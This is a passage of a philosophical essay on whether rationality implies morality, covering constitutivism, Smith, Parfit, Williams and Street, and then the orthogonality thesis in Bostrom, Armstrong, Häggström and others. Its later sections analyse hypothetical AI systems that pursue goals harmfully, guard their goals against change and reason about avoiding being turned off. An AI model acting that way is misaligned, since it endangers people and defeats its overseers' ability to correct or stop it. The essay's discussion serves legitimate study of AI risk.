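A constitutivist can accept all this. Schafer defines constitutivism as the view that a thing's nature explains the fundamental norms that apply to it. This view implies nothing about things with a different nature. He reads Enoch's objection as aimed at certain ambitious claims for constitutivism, such as that it can put an end to every normative question. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* similarly argues that the nature of agency can in principle give agents authoritative reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. French tax law applies to people who live in France, although no law requires anyone to live there. In the same way, morality could bind everyone who is an agent in the richer sense, even if a paperclip maximizer has no reason to become one.

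Someone who holds this view can still say that a human swindler is wrong about what he has reason to do. But "morality binds every rational agent" then covers only agents in the richer sense, and a machine may be extremely good at achieving its goals without being such an agent. Anyone who hopes that a superintelligence would have to recognize moral demands needs a separate argument that it would have to be this kind of agent.

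## How can a moral realist answer without Kant's derivation?

Many moral realists have never tried to derive morality from agency. Their simplest answer to Yudkowsky's 2008 post is that a claim can be true even if some mind will never accept it. If someone glues a thermometer's needle at 20 degrees, the room can still get colder. Similarly, a little grey man who makes a mind dissent changes the mind but not the facts it denies. Yudkowsky would agree, since he thinks murder would still be wrong if a pill made him want to commit it. Chris Hallquist developed this answer in his November 2013 post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*.

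### The age of the Earth

Hallquist used to be disturbed that some young-Earth creationists might keep their view whatever evidence they saw and however long they lived. He came to think that some possible mind is certainly like this, whether or not any human is, and that he could only shrug. Hardly anyone thinks this shows that there is no fact about the Earth's age. So, he argued, the possibility of a mind that no moral argument moves does not show that there are no moral facts.

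The critic of realism argues that if some mind would reject every argument for a moral claim, there is no fact of the matter about it. This inference needs a further principle, and the obvious candidate is that nothing is a fact unless every possible mind could come to accept it. That principle is false, because it is a fact that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and some possible mind could never come to accept it.

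This removes an objection to realism but gives no reason to believe that realism is true. Geologists can also say more than moral realists can about why we should trust them. The Earth's history left traces in the chemistry of rocks and meteorites, and geologists base their beliefs partly on those traces. It is hard to name a similar trace left by the wrongness of murder. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can accept Hallquist's conclusion and appeal to this difference instead.

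### Would this defend any belief at all?

Jack, a commenter on Hallquist's post, agreed that persuading every mind is a poor test of objectivity. But Jack thought people mention the 2008 post as shorthand for another worry, that nobody can say how evidence ought to change a moral belief.

A commenter called pragmatist answered that this is often clear to someone who already has some moral views. If you learn that a child is hiding in a barrel, you should become much more confident that you shouldn't use the barrel for target practice. This assumes that harming innocent children is wrong. But learning about the world also relies on prior beliefs, and a mind with unsuitable prior beliefs learns nothing from the balls it draws from an urn.

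Jack asked whether the argument was that induction and modus ponens seem objective and true even though nobody has found a foundation for them, so pragmatist's moral beliefs must be objective and true as well. pragmatist said no, and claimed only to have answered one argument against realism. Jack objected that the same answer would defend any "free-floating belief".

Suppose a man believes that a secret committee controls the weather. When we ask for evidence, he replies that we can't justify induction either. He has a point about induction, but he has given us no reason to believe in the committee. As someone else in the thread explained, refuting an argument against a belief is not the same as defending the belief. If a prosecutor's only witness turns out to have been in another city during the crime, the prosecution fails, but the defendant may still be guilty.

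pragmatist also gave reasons for treating moral beliefs differently from arbitrary ones. They were central to pragmatist's practical view of the world, and some inferences from plain facts to moral conclusions seemed almost as obvious as inductive inferences. They were also tied to other beliefs, because two worlds that were alike in every non-moral respect could not differ morally. The belief in the swans has no such support.

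A skeptic in the thread pointed out that there is no good alternative to believing in modus ponens, whereas life goes on perfectly well without objective moral truths. This objection is stronger than the charge about free-floating beliefs. Another commenter asked what exactly goes well, since Charlie can't be both in jail and free if Albert thinks he has committed a terrible sin and Brenda thinks it was a harmless lapse. The skeptic answered that people would settle this by persuading one another and passing laws, as they do now. That accurately describes how societies decide such cases. It doesn't give Charlie a justification he has to accept, but realists rarely provide one either.

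*Two Dogmas of LessWrong*, an essay defending moral realism, uses the comparison with logic and induction more ambitiously. It argues that if something seems true to competent people after careful reflection, that is some reason to believe it. We rely on this principle when we trust our memories or the axioms of mathematics. It also seems true, on reflection, that it was bad for a dinosaur to have its throat ripped out, although nobody with moral beliefs existed at the time.

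This principle needs some way to handle odd appearances. In a well-known example, a man looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, it seems to him that someone planted it on April 24, 1914. The essay quotes the reply that any normal person has plenty of evidence that nobody can tell such a thing by looking, and that this evidence outweighs the appearance. That is a good answer for a man who knows about trees, but it is less helpful against someone whose moral impressions are all strange and support one another.

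### Smith's claim that rational agents would agree

A realist could say only that some acts are wrong whether or not a rational agent would avoid them. Michael Smith goes further in *The Moral Problem* (1994), where he tries to reconcile three claims: that morality is objective, that moral judgments are necessarily connected with motivation, and that motivation requires desire, as Hume held. He explains what is desirable in terms of what we would desire if we were fully rational.

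Smith discusses this view in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024). People are open to rational criticism if they are mistaken about the means to their ends, or if they want the means much more or less than their ends warrant. They are also open to it if they would want something after vividly imagining it but don't want it yet. Smith added that a person's basic desires should be suitably general and fit together into a unified whole.

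Two people could pass all these tests and still want quite different things. Smith therefore added that something is desirable only if every possible being whose desires survived criticism would want it for its own sake. Agreement among actual people isn't enough, because it could be accidental. Even if they all happened to want nothing but pleasure, everyone in some other possible world might agree on something else.

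This makes the paperclip maximizer a much bigger problem for Smith's view than for Hallquist's. Suppose we correct all its factual mistakes and make its desires coherent, and it still wants only paperclips. Then there is nothing that every faultless agent wants. On Smith's 1994 account, it follows that nothing is desirable, even for us, so the existence of one such agent would mean that there are no moral facts for anyone.

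Smith expected agreement because moral argument can change desires. People test their principles against particular cases, revise whichever they find less convincing, and want different things as a result. He thought that people's moral beliefs would converge as the influence of religion declined and they got better at critical thinking. In his view, ideal reasoners would end up with the same beliefs, and so the same desires.

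Smith now says this argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, so Shinger ends up a utilitarian like Peter Singer and Shcanlon a contractualist like T. M. Scanlon. If one of them started from bad premises, he isn't an ideal reasoner and their disagreement doesn't matter. But we can't identify the bad premises as the ones that lead away from the moral truth, because Smith had defined the moral truth as whatever ideal reasoners would agree on.

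In 1994 Smith tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. To his credit, he now admits that he could not say what counts as either without assuming which conclusions ideal reasoners reach. Achmiz made the same complaint about "sufficiently sane" minds.

### Smith's second attempt

Smith had already begun to develop a different argument in *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013). It starts from the idea that some kinds of things come with a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar reliably steals things without getting caught. A good agent reliably finds out what the world is like and gets what it wants.

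These two abilities can conflict. Suppose a patient wants, for its own sake, to believe that her scan is clear. If she is perfect at getting what she wants, she will believe it whatever the scan shows, so she can't also be perfect at finding out the truth, which would require believing it only if the scan is clear. Hume's view allows an ideal agent to want anything, so Smith thinks the view contradicts itself. He removes the contradiction by giving every ideal agent a dominant desire not to interfere with its own pursuit of knowledge.

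Smith then extends this desire in two steps. An agent who plans to deceive herself next week is no better than one who deceives herself today, so an ideal agent must also want to protect her later abilities. She also has no more direct control over her own later beliefs than over other people's, so limiting her concern to herself would be arbitrary. Smith concludes that all ideal agents want to help everyone have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

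Much of ordinary morality would follow from these two desires. A young man promises to meet a friend at the movies and doesn't go because he no longer feels like it. He has given her a false belief, and by acting on it she has lost an evening she could have spent on something else she wanted. On Smith's account, he has interfered with both her knowledge and her ability to get what she wants.

The paperclip maximizer doesn't want to believe anything in particular, so seeking the truth rarely conflicts with making paperclips. Smith would answer that an ideal agent's abilities must work even in circumstances where it wants something else. He says that an agent is less than ideal if it lays traps for its future self in case that self acquires other desires. A paperclip maximizer that guards its goal against change does this, but by its present standard that is good planning. Smith needs to explain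 why his standard matters rather than the maximizer's.

The step from one's later self to other people is also doubtful. An agent may be unable to control either directly, but her later self will probably carry on her projects, while strangers probably won't. For example, a woman halfway through writing a novel has a reason to protect the eyesight she will have next year, and that reason does not apply to her neighbor's eyesight.

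The 2024 paper argues instead from robustness. An agent without the desires to help and not to interfere will reliably do what it has reason to do only if other agents' aims happen to suit it, if it can dominate them, or if they can't reach it. Smith thinks it is better if an agent's success doesn't depend on such luck. His ideal agents live among other ideal agents, who restrain themselves even if tempted to interfere. But having peaceful neighbors doesn't make an agent itself more robust. A machine that can defeat every other agent seems at least as robust as one that needs all the others to be ideal.

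Smith postpones the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Michael Bukoski has argued that Smith can't defend several of the premises he needs, and Lindeman replies in *A Limited Defense of Smith's Constitutivism* that he can. If Smith's argument succeeds, it establishes less agreement among ideal agents than he claimed in 1994. They would all want to help and not to interfere, but their other desires could be for anything, such as paperclips.

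### Reasons that hold whatever one wants

Derek Parfit and Scanlon take a reason to be a fact that counts in favor of doing or wanting something, and think that nobody can define "counts in favor" in simpler terms. They do not explain reasons by the desires of any agent, even an ideal one. Their view fits how we deliberate. As *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* (2014) observes, when we wonder what to do, we look for reasons that favor one course over another. We do not usually look for facts about our own desires.

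Parfit argued that reasons to take the means depend on reasons to want the end. You may have a reason to go to the pharmacy because you have a reason to get painkillers, and a reason to get painkillers because you have a reason to want your headache to stop. The chain has to begin somewhere, and for Parfit it begins with what the headache feels like, which gives you a reason to want it to stop whether or not you actually want it to.

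Parfit's most famous example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is a man who cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will come on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday he would rather have agony the next day than the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays that would explain his indifference. Parfit thought this preference irrational. If that is right, someone can be thinly rational and still fail to respond to a reason.

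The man's mistake concerns only his own pain. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) suggests a way to extend the point to other people's pain. He imagines a man called Proximus who cares more about what will happen soon, simply because it is soon, and often puts off pain although he knows this will make it worse. The obvious criticism is that a pain hurts no less for being further in the future. Parfit calls this an excellent argument, but points out that a self-interested person can't safely use it, because a pain also hurts no less for being someone else's. Anyone who thinks Proximus is irrational to ignore a pain because of when it comes should explain why it is rational to ignore a pain because of whose it is.

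This challenges egoists, but they could reply that timing sometimes matters. Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where patients have painful surgery without anesthetic and then take a drug that makes them forget it. He does not know whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had the ten-hour one, and he thinks most of us would be too. If this preference is not irrational, it is sometimes reasonable to care about when a pain occurs as well as how bad it is. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, says it is surprisingly hard to explain why some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not. The verdict about future Tuesdays is therefore easier to accept than any general theory that would explain it.

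Smith objects to the claim that nobody can define a reason, because he thinks we can explain what a reason for *belief* is. Wet streets are a reason to believe that it rained, roughly because they could help someone know that it rained by ruling out other possibilities. If "reason" means the same thing for desires, the same explanation should apply. But Hume thought that a desire doesn't represent the world as being any particular way, so there is nothing for evidence to support. Parfit could answer that Smith has explained when a fact supports a belief, but not why anyone *ought* to believe what the facts support. That "ought" may be as hard to define as the one that applies to desires.

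### Williams's challenge

Bernard Williams doubted that reasons of Parfit's kind exist. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1981), he held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from that person's existing motives. He called such reasons internal. A man who wants a gin and tonic may mistake a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because he would not want to if he knew what it was. So Williams's view allows people to be wrong about their reasons. It also counts imagination as part of deliberation, and includes loyalties and projects as well as appetites among a person's motives.

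Williams later discussed a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him cruel, selfish and ungrateful. But if nothing in his motives would lead him, on reflection, to treat her better, Williams did not see what we could add by saying that he *has a reason* to. Perhaps we would only be repeating that it would be better if he behaved differently.

On this view, a paperclip maximizer has no reason to spare people if correcting its factual beliefs would never lead it to spare them in pursuit of its goal. We can still call it dangerous and say that the world would be better without it.

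Parfit answered that Williams was talking about motivation, and that a fact can count in favor of an act even if it motivates nobody. Suppose a man knows he has a treatable illness that will be agonizing next year, but no amount of reflection would make him care. Most people would say that he has a strong reason to see a doctor. If Williams replies that the man has no such reason, his view seems to leave out something important about the man's situation.

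Realists can also accept much of what Williams says about deliberation. They can agree that the cruel husband has a reason to be kinder only if deliberating *well* would move him to be kinder, and add that deliberating well includes noticing what matters. But this reply relies on thick rationality again. Williams would ask what noticing what matters consists of, if a man can be well informed, imaginative and consistent and still fail to do it.

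Scanlon avoids some of this trouble by using "irrational" narrowly, for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. The cruel husband is wrong about his reasons, as a sensible person can be wrong about history, but he may not be irrational in this sense. A realist who follows Scanlon can therefore call the paperclip maximizer rational and still say that it has a reason to stop.

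### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who makes no mistakes of fact or logic and wants above all to make other people suffer. Sharon Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. She thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values together with the facts. On her view, if Caligula really is as Gibbard describes him, he has most reason to torture people.

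Many readers take this conclusion as a refutation of Street's view. She argues in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) that the conclusion looks worse than it is because we imagine these characters carelessly. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, reports her discussion of Parfit's man and replies to it.

In one version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight. He then resembles a series of people at war, with the selves of other days planning agony for Tuesday's self, who tries to escape it. In the other version, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that he feels calmly detached from pain once a week, as a monk might while walking on hot coals. Indy no longer seems irrational, because his pain on Tuesdays does not make him suffer in the ordinary way.

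The blog post objects that Indy's Tuesdays are then different from his other days, so he isn't a man who ignores equally bad pain because of its date. It proposes a test with a machine that can produce any experience. Indy chooses between moderate suffering next Wednesday and intense suffering the day before, when the machine will make him think it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he isn't truly indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

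This is a good reply to Street's description of Indy, but it still relies on our finding the second choice irrational, which Street could attribute to our difficulty in imagining a mind so unlike our own. Such preferences can be coherent. A programmer could write a planner that assigns a penalty of 10 to each unit of damage to itself on most days and 0 on Tuesdays. Given a choice between 100 units of damage on Tuesday and 1 unit on Wednesday, it would always take the 100, because the total penalty would be 0 instead of 10, and there would be no contradiction in its doing so. Calling the planner irrational seems less natural than calling the man irrational, though, probably because we assume that the planner feels nothing.

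Caligula is a harder case for a rationalist than the man who ignores Tuesdays. That man might fail Smith's requirement that desires be suitably general, since he makes an exception for one day of the week. Caligula wants everyone else to suffer every day, with no such exception. The paperclip maximizer's goal is just as general, so the requirement would not rule it out either.

Street also uses coherent diversity to argue that realists could not know the moral truth. Natural selection shaped our values because certain values helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If moral facts played no part in this, our values would match them only by a remarkable coincidence. A different history might have produced creatures who held different values with equal confidence.

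A realist offers two replies in the discussion under the philosophy blog post *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018). The first is that we can test any small group of our beliefs against the rest, but we can't doubt them all at once and still have something to reason with. The second is that perhaps what matters is whether a system of beliefs fits the facts, even if the person who holds it can't prove this to someone who shares none of those beliefs.

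Caligula could also test his opinions about torture against his other opinions and claim that his system is the one that fits the facts. The realist has to say that Caligula would be wrong, although no argument will show him this. That is uncomfortable, but we are in a similar position with the mind that expects the opposite of whatever has happened before. One difference is that this mind's predictions keep failing, whereas events may never contradict what Caligula expects.

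### What each kind of realism costs

Hallquist's comparison is enough for realists who claim only that there are moral truths. The 2008 argument is about what minds accept, so it does not threaten their claim. They can say that turning people into paperclips is wrong even though the machine is indifferent. But they cannot predict from their realism what the machine will do. Two engineers could disagree about whether there are moral facts and still make the same forecast, since each would have to look at the machine's design and training.

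Gibbard's Caligula is a problem for realists who expect moral truth to move every rational mind. They could say that he would change if he reasoned well enough, but then they need an account of good reasoning that doesn't assume their moral conclusions, and Smith gave up his first attempt at one. Or they could say that nobody could want what Caligula wants and be as coherent as Gibbard supposes. They would then have to find the incoherence, and his goal seems no harder to pursue consistently than making paperclips.

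Parfit's view lies between these two. It implies that Caligula has a decisive reason to stop torturing people and would want to stop if he responded to that reason as he should. But it gives his prisoners no grounds to expect that he will.

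## What follows if an AI can be intelligent without being rational?

People who warn about AI can grant Kant's claim that every fully rational agent would act morally, and reply that a machine could be extremely capable without being fully rational in that sense. Such a machine would be dangerous even if Kant was right.

### Attaching a goal to a predictor

The LessWrong commenter nshepperd gave a short version of this answer in November 2013. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky's general argument doesn't apply if we consider only rational minds, but thought it was easy to repair. Suppose we have a method for working out which actions cause which outcomes. We can then write a program that uses the method to find and carry out the action that leads to whatever outcome we choose. Nobody will stop this program by saying "don't do that", because being persuaded isn't an action that leads to its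 goal.

For example, suppose a planner ranks plans only by their expected number of paperclips. It could buy steel wire, with a 90 per cent chance of getting enough for 100,000 paperclips and otherwise none. Or it could strip the steel out of a working hospital, with a 70 per cent chance of getting enough for 200,000 and otherwise none. The expected numbers are 90,000 and 140,000, so it prefers the hospital plan. A nurse then argues that patients would die and that killing them is wrong. The planner finds no flaw in the argument and adds "stripping the hospital is wrong" to its beliefs. But the new belief doesn't change the expected number of paperclips from either plan, so the planner still prefers the hospital plan.

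The nurse would do better to mention that the hospital has armed guards. If this lowers the chance of success from 70 to 40 per cent, the expected number of paperclips falls to 80,000 and the planner buys the wire. So the planner responds to arguments, but only to those about how many paperclips it will get. It meets every requirement of thin rationality. It contains no little grey man, and no bookmaker could take its money without risk. Its ranking rule is an ordinary case of expected utility theory, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this theory sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable.

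TheAncientGeek, who had argued that a successful AI would be persuadable, replied that people can build many dangerous things, and that the significant question is what a well-meaning research project would produce. nshepperd's repair shows only that a machine could be thinly rational and still ignore moral arguments. This refutes the claim that intelligence alone would necessarily make a machine moral, but it doesn't answer TheAncientGeek's question, which is a reasonable one.

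### From intelligence to morality in two steps

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered what would have to be true for Kant's view to protect us in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more intelligent successors, which design still more intelligent ones. On Hume's view, a system can have arbitrary values however intelligent and rational it is. On Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational system would be fully moral. Chalmers observed that if Kant is right, and if more intelligent systems are also more rational, morality would increase with intelligence.

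This reasoning has two steps, from intelligence to rationality and from rationality to morality, and Kant argued only for the second. Chalmers noted that someone could accept Kant's view and still reject the first step. An agent might be intelligent without being rational, or Kant might have in mind a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not grow with intelligence.

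Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume. He thought it clear that at least a limited system can keep its goals separate from its reasoning, but he was less sure that every AI would work this way, that humans do, or that this is an effective way to build an AI. Those doubts apply to nshepperd's program. Someone could easily write it for a small problem, such as finding the shortest route between two towns, but nobody had written a version that could run a steel company.

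Chalmers also pointed out that if intelligence did make systems more rational in Kant's sense, designers would have less control over the systems' values. A later system might decide that the values its designers gave it were irrational and reject them, though its new values might be better.

### Bostrom's missing faculty

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explicitly rejects the first step. Its orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a logically possible agent. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis is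 about what is possible, and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids stating the orthogonality thesis in terms of rationality because some philosophers use that word for something more demanding. His example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. This man could be excellent at planning, and therefore very intelligent, even if he lacks some sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality requires. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational.

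*The domain of orthogonality* denies that the man in this example could in general have impeccable instrumental rationality. This objection has some merit. Suppose that on Monday he pays a $500 deposit for an agonizing treatment on Tuesday, because the alternative is a mildly painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, so he cancels and loses the deposit. If he does this every week, he is a poor planner. But Bostrom could instead use the example of a paperclip maximizer, which wants the same thing every day, so its later plans don't undo its earlier ones.

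Bostrom then concedes much more to the moral rationalist for the sake of argument. He supposes that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that whoever fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. He argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because an agent might have impeccable instrumental rationality but lack "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or a faculty it would need to comprehend the moral facts fully.

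This reply works only if instrumental rationality can exist without the faculty of responding to moral reasons, and Bostrom does not argue for that at length. Accounting requires the ability to add but not the ability to see color. The Kantian would have to show that planning requires responding to moral reasons as accounting requires adding. The hospital example suggests otherwise, since the planner compared the plans correctly without using any such faculty.

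Bostrom concentrates on intelligence because he considers it the most relevant concept for predicting what different systems would do. A system might fail to meet many standards of prudence or morality and still greatly influence the world.

### Does the thesis depend on Hume?

If Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, learning moral truths would not by itself change what a machine does. Bostrom says Hume's view would support his thesis, but that he doesn't need it. He offers three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Or its makers might build it so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

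John Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, assessed all three. He expected a committed moral realist to reject the first because true moral beliefs would overwhelm any other motive. He thought the second harder to defeat, because Bostrom only has to say that a machine can get what it wants without true beliefs about morality, not that its beliefs would be false in general. He found the third hard to imagine. Danaher was inclined to accept a version of the view that moral beliefs motivate, but he was uncertain, and concluded that we should proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

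A commenter in *Superintelligence 9*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's work, accused Bostrom of splitting hairs. The commenter argued that we can measure a motive's strength only by comparing it with other motives, so if a machine's desire for paperclips could always outweigh its moral beliefs, those beliefs motivate only weakly, which is nearly what Hume thought. This seems right about the first of Bostrom's three suggestions. The second depends less on Hume's view, since a machine that never acquires the moral belief would behave the same way whether or not the belief would have moved it.

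Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the thesis famous. Danaher found little difference between its arguments and those of the earlier paper, and a note in the book repeats the point about Hume almost word for word. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) finds one change of emphasis, which is that the book no longer calls the constraints on combining goals with intelligence "weak", as Bostrom did in 2012. The post argues that these constraints rule out enormous numbers of combinations, so the thesis is, strictly speaking, false. But it agrees with what it takes to be Bostrom's main point, that the goals of possible intelligent beings vary far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

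### Armstrong's three stages

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong says the thesis is false if we take it literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use, as when it would need twenty years to check what its goal was. He argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal. He would prefer "efficient" to "intelligent", because he only means that an agent is effective at achieving its goals in a wide range of situations.

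An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, explains his strategy. Some people assume that a smart enough AI would find the right morality. He wanted them to give positive arguments for this, so he asks what they would have to believe about three kinds of agent.

He begins with ideal agents. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that would be about as good as possible at collecting rewards, whatever the rewards are given for. No real computer could run it, but we can imagine asking it to design an efficient AI that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If AIXI could do this, such an AI is possible. Someone who denies that AIXI could do this must name a goal for which it would fail, and must also say that a rich human society could not achieve that goal however hard it tried, because such a society is itself a kind of efficient system. That is very hard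 to believe about paperclips, since a wealthy country that put its whole economy into making them would make a great many.

Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we could work out how to make lots of them without any special difficulty. So a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without being paid. A Kantian might object that people who took the aliens' money would still refuse to kill for it. Many would, but which plan yields the most paperclips doesn't depend on whether the person asking is willing to carry it out.

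Armstrong next argues that if we can build AIs about as intelligent as humans, there is very little constraint on their goals. Some designs store the goal separately, so engineers can replace it. For other designs, he says we could probably build an AI with any goal that humans have had, including those of saints and serial killers. He then extends the range to goals that humans pursue only as a means to something else. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at almost any task, and he is no less intelligent for it. Engineers could reproduce this arrangement in one program, with a simple component that measures how many paperclips the system is making and punishes a much cleverer component whose overriding goal is to survive.

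Anyone who still denies the thesis has to say that this trick would fail, along with every other trick engineers might try. Calling serial killers irrational doesn't help the denier, because if a killer can be both irrational and clever, then cleverness doesn't require whatever the killer lacks. Armstrong also lists scientists whose characters ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) to murderous (Ted Kaczynski). These few chosen examples show that someone can be intelligent without being moral, though they can't show that intelligence and morality are uncorrelated.

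Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence. A superintelligence would have to come from some process, perhaps a series of AIs that improve themselves, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two claims against the thesis. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence we design could have certain large categories of goals. *Convergence* is the stronger claim that every superintelligence we design would end up with one of a small set of goals. The hope that AI will discover morality is usually a form of convergence.

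Defenders of convergence must believe, oddly, that a company able to build a superintelligence would always fail to give it the goal of maximizing the company's profits, even if the company knew about the danger and took every precaution. Armstrong also asks why anyone would expect such failures to lead to the same few goals. If designers can't control the result, it might just as well vary more than they intended.

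His cleverest argument concerns what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Engineers who built one could connect it to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary AI would query the Oracle about the outcome of each option and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. This is nshepperd's repair, with the predictor and the goal in separate machines. A defender of convergence could reply that anything wise enough to be an Oracle would refuse to help, but then nobody could build a reliable Oracle. The defender would have to accept that a machine can predict the consequences of any plan only if it has the right goals.

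Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for AIs we could build. The draft said that we could give them more or less any final goal, whereas the published paper says that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what their goals could be. He admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness than against convergence. He also acknowledges that most of the strange consequences he lists at the first stage follow from a single claim. These consequences show how strong that claim is, but they aren't separate evidence against it.

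Armstrong mentions that A. Kornai took Gewirth's argument as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. According to Gewirth, any agent that denies others the right to freedom and well-being contradicts itself. Even if he was right, such an agent might still be efficient. The planner would be logically committed to respecting the patients' rights, but it would strip the hospital just as quickly unless something in its design made it act on that commitment. To get from Gewirth's argument to convergence, someone would have to show that machines with this contradiction can't work well or that nobody can build them.

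*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects that people often support the thesis just by saying they can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. We can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects, but we would still expect an AI that reasons well in general to accept evolution. This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on imagination alone. It is weaker against nshepperd and Armstrong, who describe how someone might build such a machine, although they don't show that developers are likely to do so.

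### Two meanings of "intelligence"

nshepperd had accused TheAncientGeek of using "rational" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a similar accusation against the people who warn about AI. They reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. AI may well become superintelligent, and humans could not control it if it did.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
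3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if we interpret them charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means *general* intelligence. Bostrom's book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. In the second premise it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds a third meaning in the book, a single quantity that measures how effective a mind is overall.

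The obvious remedy is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. A person whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could realize there were better things to do. An AI that surpassed us in virtually every domain should also be able to revise its goals in this way, so the second premise would no longer be plausible.

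They then consider instrumental intelligence. Programs that play the board game Go are already far better at it than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider its wider situation and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But a program that could do that should also be able to consider whether winning at Go matters. According to the usual argument, the program can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its thinking "arbitrary".

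They do not conclude that AI is safe, since a merely instrumental system could still do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that they may be mistaken, and that the stakes are high enough to justify further work.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies to Müller and Cannon that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. They had listed four things that defenders of the standard argument might say about a superintelligence: that it can't reflect on its goals, that it can but doesn't, that it reflects on them but never revises them, or that it revises them but doesn't act on the new ones. Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence can do whatever we can, and the last because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks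 it would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though nobody knows how often, but would very rarely revise them. As Bostrom had argued in 2003, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any new goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by that existing goal, and switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips.

Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, its captor will make a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after it forever. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. It has reflected on its final goal and changed it, as Müller and Cannon said a general intelligence could, but only to get more paperclips. Häggström doubts that intelligence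 has any part that doesn't serve some goal.

One of Müller and Cannon's own illustrations seems to support him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps working out which goals matter now and may give up a battle to win the war. The general has a much broader view than the soldier, but her final goal, winning the war, stays the same. A machine needs that breadth to be dangerous, and it could have it without ever asking whether its final goal is just.

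Häggström also replies to the charge that the line between thoughts is arbitrary. A thought might be accessible to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the machine can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can. But greater intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Häggström says the same about the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, doing so has zero utility, so the claim is false.

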